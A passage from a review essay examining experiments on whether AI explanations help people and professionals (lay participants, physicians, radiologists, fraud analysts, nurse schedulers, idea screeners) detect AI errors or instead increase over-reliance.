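Bansal and colleagues wanted to give explanations a fair chance, so they chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. Their study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In a pilot, people working alone had been right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews, and 67% of the LSAT questions.

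The comparison group saw the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME identified the words that contributed most to the prediction, and the screen highlighted them. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the system's answer, drawing on a test-preparation book. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% of cases right, which they couldn't do by always following the system.

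On the beer reviews, people who saw the system's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the system alone, so the pairs achieved complementarity, doing better than either alone. When people also saw highlighted words, their accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a person did no better than highlights chosen by LIME.

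This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the predicted answer raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy instead rose by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors were easy for people to see.

Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for both possible answers whenever the system's confidence was lower than usual. People then agreed with the system less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. On the reviews, the system was still right in 18 of the 25 cases where its confidence was lowest, so doubting it more could easily lead people to reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

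The participants' comments suggest why the explanations didn't expose more errors. In a sample of comments the researchers classified, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 had used them to check the system's reasoning. Checking was rarest on the LSAT questions, where it would have taken the most work.

### Explanations that exposed errors

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people in earlier experiments had skipped checking the AI's answers because it took about as much effort as doing the task. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and tested this in maze tasks with 731 participants.

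Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. A simulated system named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the participants' accuracy in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the system's path drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, its path always went through a wall.

On the large mazes, the drawn path reduced over-reliance, and in a further analysis it also raised accuracy. On the small and medium mazes, it made no clear difference to over-reliance, though the researchers had expected a benefit on the medium ones. Tracing a path takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but on a small maze a person can find the exit almost as quickly without help.

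A second study replaced the drawn path with the same directions in words ("left, left, up, right"). Over-reliance was higher than with the drawn path and no different from that with the prediction alone. In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong prediction, though each saw only about three wrong predictions. A fourth study raised the reward for solving a maze correctly from one cent to 50 cents, and over-reliance fell. In the last study, people valued an explanation more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

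### Whether the cost of checking reconciles the two

Effort explains part of the conflict. To check a highlighted word in a beer review, a participant has to read the review, and anyone who has read it already knows whether the drinker liked the beer. An LSAT question is harder, so an easy check would have been useful, but checking a two-sentence argument for one answer still requires understanding the question and comparing the other options. On this account, neither kind of explanation should have reduced over-reliance, and generally neither did.

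But the effort of checking doesn't explain why over-reliance rose on two of the three tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study. The written directions in the maze study were tedious to check, yet they left over-reliance unchanged. A likely reason for the difference is what the explanations contained when the system was wrong. A wrong path through a maze always crossed a wall, so the explanation itself showed the error. A wrong LSAT answer came with the best argument a person could write for it, and a misjudged beer review came with genuine words of praise. Someone who only glanced at either of these would find support for the wrong answer.

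So it seems to matter both that checking the AI's answer takes less effort than doing the task and that the check can reveal a wrong answer. I would not rely much on this beyond these tasks, because neither team varied the two conditions separately and the studies differed in other ways. For instance, Bansal and colleagues' comparison group saw confidence scores, while the maze participants did not.

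People may also differ in how willing they are to check. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed loan and hiring decisions by 242 people. Some saw feature attributions, and others saw rules or summaries of the whole model. When the system was right, people with attributions had about 1.5 times the odds of deciding correctly. When the system was wrong and its confidence was low, attributions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among those who do. The last result is based on only 133 decisions, and nobody in the analysis saw a prediction without an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested for a similar effect on their large mazes and found none.

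### The pooled results

Haag's meta-analysis pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between set answers, and Haag did not restrict the analysis to lay participants. The standardised difference in this analysis is the gap between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gap of 5 percentage points.

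| Comparison | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no support | 0.52 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 |
| – similar cases | 0.07 |
| – counterfactuals (including anchors) | −0.02 |

The first row covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. If scores had a spread of 10 points, people who saw predictions with explanations would get about five more cases in 100 right than people working alone, but only one more than people who saw predictions without explanations. The 95% interval for the second difference is 0.01 to 0.16, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

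The overall figure may also be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after the fact. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. The difference was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, and leaving out only the high-risk studies lowered the overall figure to 0.07. Neither result was statistically significant.

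The differences between types of explanation could have been due to chance. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. In the maze study, for example, the same path helped when it was drawn on the maze but not when it was written beside it.

Explanations can affect people even when the average effect is near zero. In Bansal and colleagues' study, they had two effects that nearly cancelled out. Haag pooled overall accuracy, so the analysis can't show how often this happened in other studies. It also treats predictions with and without a confidence score as the same baseline, although those with a score are harder to improve on.

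### Whether participants had a chance to learn

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which tested for complementarity, meaning that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to do better than both where people were more accurate than the system, and to fall short where the system was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the difference.

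Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of these studies gave participants no way to improve. They re-examined all 74 and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies included groups that got such feedback. Without it, participants can't learn which kinds of cases the system handles badly, or which kinds of explanations tend to accompany its mistakes.

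The results with explanations seemed to depend on feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a standardised difference of 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval around this estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This pattern is interesting, but it is weak evidence that feedback makes explanations work. Only 24 of the 370 results involved both feedback and explanations, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The measure of success is also a problem, because a person and a system together can outperform either alone even if the explanation contributes nothing. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants, working with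 the system, outperformed both, but they did just as well without explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Such feedback is also scarce outside the laboratory, where a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### When the explanation is wrong

In the maze study, a wrong prediction always came with a visibly wrong path. Real explanation programs also make mistakes, so a correct prediction can come with a bad explanation, and a wrong prediction with a convincing one. Spitzer and colleagues' bird study included all four combinations of correct and incorrect predictions and explanations. Participants named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the system's answer and an explanation, which was either a written description or three photographs of supposedly similar birds. An explanation counted as correct if it matched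 the species the system had named, even if that species was wrong.

The 53 participants who knew less about birds did worse with incorrect explanations. With photographs, they were right 49% of the time when the explanations were correct and 37% when the explanations were incorrect. With written descriptions, the figures were 49% and 43%.

When more knowledgeable birders were right at first and the system then wrongly contradicted them, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the system's claim, but only 29% of the time if they did. Seeing three consistent photographs of the wrong bird made the wrong answer more believable, so a developer who improves the match between explanations and predictions could make the system's errors harder to catch. Everyone in the study saw some explanation, so it can't show whether they would have done better with none.

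### How much of the explanation people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations but found that many participants hardly read them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice.

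The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This result is less worrying because the instruction was in the easiest case, where the system agreed with the answer everyone had already chosen. People generally spent about half as long on the system's suggestion when it agreed with them. Skipping the reasons for an answer they already hold is a sensible way to save time, unless they and the system are both wrong.

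Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on hard cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the system's suggestion to 72.3% afterward, close to the system's own 73%.

The format of the explanation affected how people responded when the system disagreed with them. Different groups saw the same feature attributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. Only the chart and the text made people significantly more likely to switch to the system's answer than no explanation did. Among people with no experience of AI, those who got the text switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with AI experience did better with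 the same text, switching 51% of the time when the system was right and 37% when it was wrong. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the groups were small.

### Persuasive written rationales

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of a written rationale matters. GPT-4o, now an old model, predicted whether people earned above a certain income or whether students passed a course, and wrote a rationale for each prediction. Three groups of participants saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive version of the rationale, and a fourth group saw only the prediction. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

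Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. People followed the system more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme version's effect was weaker still, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. A vendor doesn't need persuasive language to increase reliance, since a plain paragraph was enough to do so here.

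People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Further analysis suggested that adding rationales led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, with at least as large an increase for the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with word highlights and short arguments, and here it appeared even though participants got feedback after every case. Twenty cases may be too few for participants to learn much from, but the result doesn't support the idea that feedback alone will fix the problem.

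### Choosing whether to see an explanation

All these experiments showed people the explanation automatically, but a reviewer at work often has to click to open it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see it. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and some of the consequences were real, since their decisions determined who received actual loans of $10,000. In the main task, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants allocated an interest-free loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the system had rated low risk and the other high risk.

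About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction, but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

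Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations showed that the system penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants became more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation, which could cost them money. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. The gap almost vanished when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones, which fits this interpretation much better than the idea that people paid for results don't want to waste time reading.

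The maze study suggested that higher rewards make people check more carefully. Chan's result shows that this depends on what the reward is for. Fifty cents for a correct maze encourages people to look for errors, but a bonus for repaid loans gives them a reason not to look for discrimination. If a bank pays its loan officers based on repayment, they therefore have a reason not to use an explanation button offered as a safeguard against bias.

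A second experiment removed the question of fairness and gave participants the kind of private knowledge that the standard design leaves out. The system had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

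Participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate, although this news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was behind the label, the label rested on a misunderstanding and they could discount it, but otherwise the certificate gave them no reason to do so. The loan reviewer who knows about the recording error is in the same position. Participants' offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through how the two pieces of information fitted together.

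## Experiments with professionals

Doctors and fraud analysts know far more about their tasks than lay participants do, so they may be better at recognising a bad reason in an explanation. Several research teams have tested this, with conflicting results.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

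The 623 lay participants each saw 12 photographs of skin and decided whether they showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The system was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the predicted label, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images.

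On average, lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the system's help. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on what they saw:

| Shown to lay people | System right | System wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

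The rationale did better overall because the system was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the system was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at lower levels of system accuracy, adding the rationale would do more harm than good below about 58%. The four versions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the extra harm from the rationale when the system was wrong was significant.

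The wrong rationales rarely contained made-up details. In one case the system misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and the rationale was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, but unusual moles can have it too. A lay person who checked the photograph could easily have found some support for the wrong answer, as people did with the wrong LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' study.

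Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the system was right, lay people did better with poor rationales than with poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, so the quality of the content can't have persuaded them. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have made the rationales sound confident.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, drawn from a pool of 34 conditions. The system was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the system's advice raised this by 21.5 points. When the system was wrong, its advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

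Clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when it came with a written rationale, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval in the study's preprint runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. The published version doesn't seem to have changed this, since DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures and reports that the difference was not significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study, nevertheless states that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

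### How much the physicians had to lose

Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't lose much accuracy. If that rate also held for the cases the system got wrong, they started with the right diagnosis in about one in nine of those cases. In the rest, a physician could replace one wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis without changing accuracy. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that physicians rejected bad advice.

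The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. With the system's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the system's 79%. When the researchers counted all three diagnoses, the system's help raised accuracy by 43.5 points, about twice the gain for the first diagnosis alone. Many physicians apparently kept their own diagnosis at the top of the list and put the system's below it. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives up much of the benefit when the system is so much more accurate.

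A better test of expertise is to give the same task to less expert people, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the system was right. The difference was statistically significant, but the measure doesn't separate deference from skill. Someone who ignored the system but couldn't diagnose the few cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%), because people who are worse at the task are more likely to meet the definition.

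*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians judged what was causing patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI predictions. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

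Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the result for clinicians without heat maps. Medical training evidently doesn't prevent people from being misled by wrong predictions. Heat maps also require clinicians to work out what the highlighted area implies about the model, which is different from reading X-rays, the task they trained for.

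Written rationales may also have made confidence a better guide to accuracy among Xu and colleagues' physicians. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 among physicians who saw rationales and 0.08 when physicians had no help from the system. If rationales also strengthen this correlation across a single physician's cases, they could help reviewers decide which cases to escalate, even without making their diagnoses more accurate.

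### Seeing the system's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the system's answer. Some made a diagnosis, then saw the answer and decided again. Others saw it from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. By the second decision, both groups had received the same information, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. This was true for both lay people and physicians.

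More people were deferential when they saw the system's answer first. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written rationales. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's university department, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. But the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four people.

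Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's. Their results make this plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that rationales make lay people defer more to the system.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A trial with radiologists found that written reasoning helped. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported on 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 patients. Each case had a short written description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

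One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. "Followed" in the table means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or the first one on its list. The ranges show how this varied depending on whether the explanation was correct.

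| Advice | Average length | Model right | Gain over no support | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

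Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If the one extra correct diagnosis turned every radiologist's answer on that case from wrong to right, it would account for 5 points.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the diagnosis-only group. When they kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group was right 94.0% of the time and the diagnosis-only group 89.6%, not a significant difference. The second analysis is cleaner, but it leaves out the cases where advice could have made the most difference.

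The gain over the diagnosis alone also weakened when the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, and it was no longer significant at the 5% level (P = 0.081). The gain over no support remained significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table doesn't support this when the reasoning is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25–31%). They improved by following right advice more often. This is still a better result than in the dermatology study, where lay people followed both right and wrong advice more often when they saw a rationale. But GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so greater trust alone could have produced the gain.

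The list of five had the opposite problem. Radiologists adopted the model's first suggestion in most of the cases where it was wrong, even though the format should have suited them because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. The trial didn't record radiologists' answers before they saw the advice, so they might have made some of these errors anyway.

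### Why the two medical studies disagree

The primary care physicians did 8.1 points worse with a written rationale than with a prediction alone, while the radiologists did 7.2 points better. The 95% intervals of the two estimates overlap, and a true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both.

If the difference between the two studies is real, the most likely cause is the advice participants received. In the dermatology study, a separate image classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V only explained them, so asking for a rationale couldn't improve the prediction. In the radiology trial, asking for a rationale could change the prediction itself, and apparently improved it. The predictions shown without explanations also differed, because the dermatology system displayed its confidence, which is useful in itself, while the radiology model gave no probabilities.

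The radiologists could also check more of what they read than the physicians in the dermatology study could. One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed masses in her liver. GPT-4's reasoning connected these facts to a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, and a radiologist could compare each step with the case description. The physicians in the dermatology study had only a photograph, so checking a claim about an irregular border required the kind of visual judgement they already found difficult.

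Expertise could also matter, because the radiologists were working in their own field and the primary care physicians were outside theirs. But the radiology trial's results were broadly similar for general radiologists and for specialists diagnosing cases in their own specialty, which gives little reason to think that more specialised knowledge makes reasoning more useful.

The two studies differ too much for me to separate these causes. A better experiment would record the first answers of doctors in a single specialty, then show them the same diagnoses with and without reasoning. It should also use newer models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4V are several generations old. A current model's reasoning would probably contain fewer obvious mistakes, which could make its wrong answers harder to catch.

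### Dermatologists with explanations in their own terms

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists in their own field. The researchers trained an AI system on explanations that dermatologists had written for images of moles and melanomas. The system could therefore name the features that dermatologists look for and mark where they appeared, whereas a heat map only highlights a region.

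Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 magnified images, first with the system's predictions alone and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant but small, equivalent to about half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

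The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed. A second look might have helped them even without explanations, so the 2.8-point gain may overstate the explanations' effect. Changing the order for half the dermatologists would have let the researchers separate the two effects.

The study also used eye tracking and found that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system or when the image was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. Reviewers should put more effort into such cases, but the result doesn't show that the extra effort led to better decisions.

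An earlier study with a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Those results can't show whether the extra trust was justified, which is one reason to also measure accuracy.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy can be a poor measure of professional work, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated a 2021 fraud-detection experiment under more realistic conditions and reached a different conclusion (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

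Both experiments used the same three professional analysts and real orders from a large online merchant. The merchant's model scores each order for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most orders below 500 and declines most above 617, and analysts review those in between.

In Jesus and colleagues' 2021 experiment, half the orders were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline them. The researchers judged the decisions by measures such as accuracy, which weight every order equally, and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15%, measured the cost of mistakes in dollars, and let the analysts escalate orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

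To do this, they had to estimate what each mistake costs. If an analyst blocks a legitimate $100 order, the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale. It also has a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future business is worth an estimated three times the order. The expected loss is therefore $100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, and risks penalties and further fraud. The researchers then calculated:

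dollar regret = total loss from mistakes / total revenue if every decision had been right

The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition. TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method, is for models made of decision trees. The last two rows are for placebo explanations, which highlighted randomly chosen features or meaningless ones, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp.

| Shown to analysts | Dollar regret | Time per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
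|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| With fraud score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
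| With score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate and halved the number of orders they escalated. It did not significantly reduce dollar regret, because the analysts caught about the same share of fraud as before and missed fraud costs more than other mistakes.

None of the real explanations significantly improved accuracy, dollar regret or the escalation rate over the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds an order. The analysts rated the information in the placebo explanations as much worse, but they decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

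LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest dollar regret. Those differences may be due to chance, but they illustrate why the choice of measure matters. With fraud in 15% of orders, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

The explanations did make the analysts feel better informed. The share of decisions they said they were sure about was more than 10 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone. A company that surveyed its analysts would probably conclude that the explanations were working.

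This experiment could have missed a moderate effect. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the drop in fraud caught from 49.3% with the score to 38.4% with TreeSHAP was a difference of about eight orders. Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in sequence, with the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore the explanations by then. It's unclear which change reversed the 2021 result, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the options and the measure of success together. Their experiment is the better guide to this merchant's work, but it doesn't show that the earlier finding was a fluke.

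In interviews, the analysts asked for more specific information than a list of important features. They wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details of the order. Reviewers normally don't get the first of these, which is a track record of the explanations.

### Where nurse schedulers looked

An explanation can also change how professionals review advice without changing what they decide. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when too many are on duty. The 16 participants were four nurses and 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts regularly. Each person considered six suggestions with a short reason, such as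 "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

The participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions when they came with reasons and 4.44 when they did not. Their confidence was also almost the same in both cases. But eye tracking showed that the reasons drew their attention away from the shift plan. The median share of viewing time on the plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%.

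Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as people using the explanation as reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves. That would be worrying, because a manager would notice from the plan that a suggested change leaves an inexperienced team on a night shift. However, extra text takes time to read, so some shift in attention was inevitable. The study also didn't measure whether each suggestion was good, so it can't show whether the participants' decisions got worse. Some people missed the explanations altogether.

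Most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. As with the fraud analysts, their comments on the explanations were more positive than any change in their decisions.

The managers and nurses had more trouble with a shaded band that showed the range of likely values for each staffing forecast, which was also meant to help them judge the system. When asked which day was the most uncertain, they often picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale when the band was present. They were experts in scheduling but not in reading prediction intervals, and a short note on the screen didn't make up for that lack of expertise.

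### Screening new ideas

The largest experiment outside medicine took place during a real competition. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports that the competition was a global health contest run by MIT Solve, and that 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. Some screeners worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, either by itself or with a written rationale.

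Both groups with AI recommendations screened better than screeners working alone, and were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. Screeners were more likely to accept a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led screeners to reject promising but unconventional entries.

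People followed the system more often but screened no better, which suggests that they also gave up some overrides that would have been right. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business article about the experiment, reports that rationales suppressed these "productive overrides". Right overrides are harder to identify here than in melanoma diagnosis, where a biopsy can settle the question. Whether an early-stage idea deserves to advance is partly a matter of opinion, so any measure of the screeners' errors depends on whose judgement the researchers use as the standard.

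Expertise offered less protection in this experiment than the dermatology study might suggest. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the project, found that rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise. The pace may have contributed, since the working-paper version by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues attributes the increased reliance to the mental load of screening ideas quickly. The criteria probably mattered too. An expert can check a claim that an entry lacks a working prototype by looking at the entry, but may struggle to refute a well-written argument that the idea isn't novel enough.

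## Experiments that change the review procedure

In many experiments so far, people saw the system's answer before they had thought much about the case themselves. Some researchers suspect that this is the real problem, so they change when the reviewer sees the output, what the reviewer has to do first, and who else judges the case.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Medicine already used them, for example as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

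In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated system found the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each proposed replacement.

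Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- Decide first: the participant chose, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the choice.
- Wait: the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.
- Ask: they appeared only if the participant clicked a button.

The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them.

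| | No system | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, system wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

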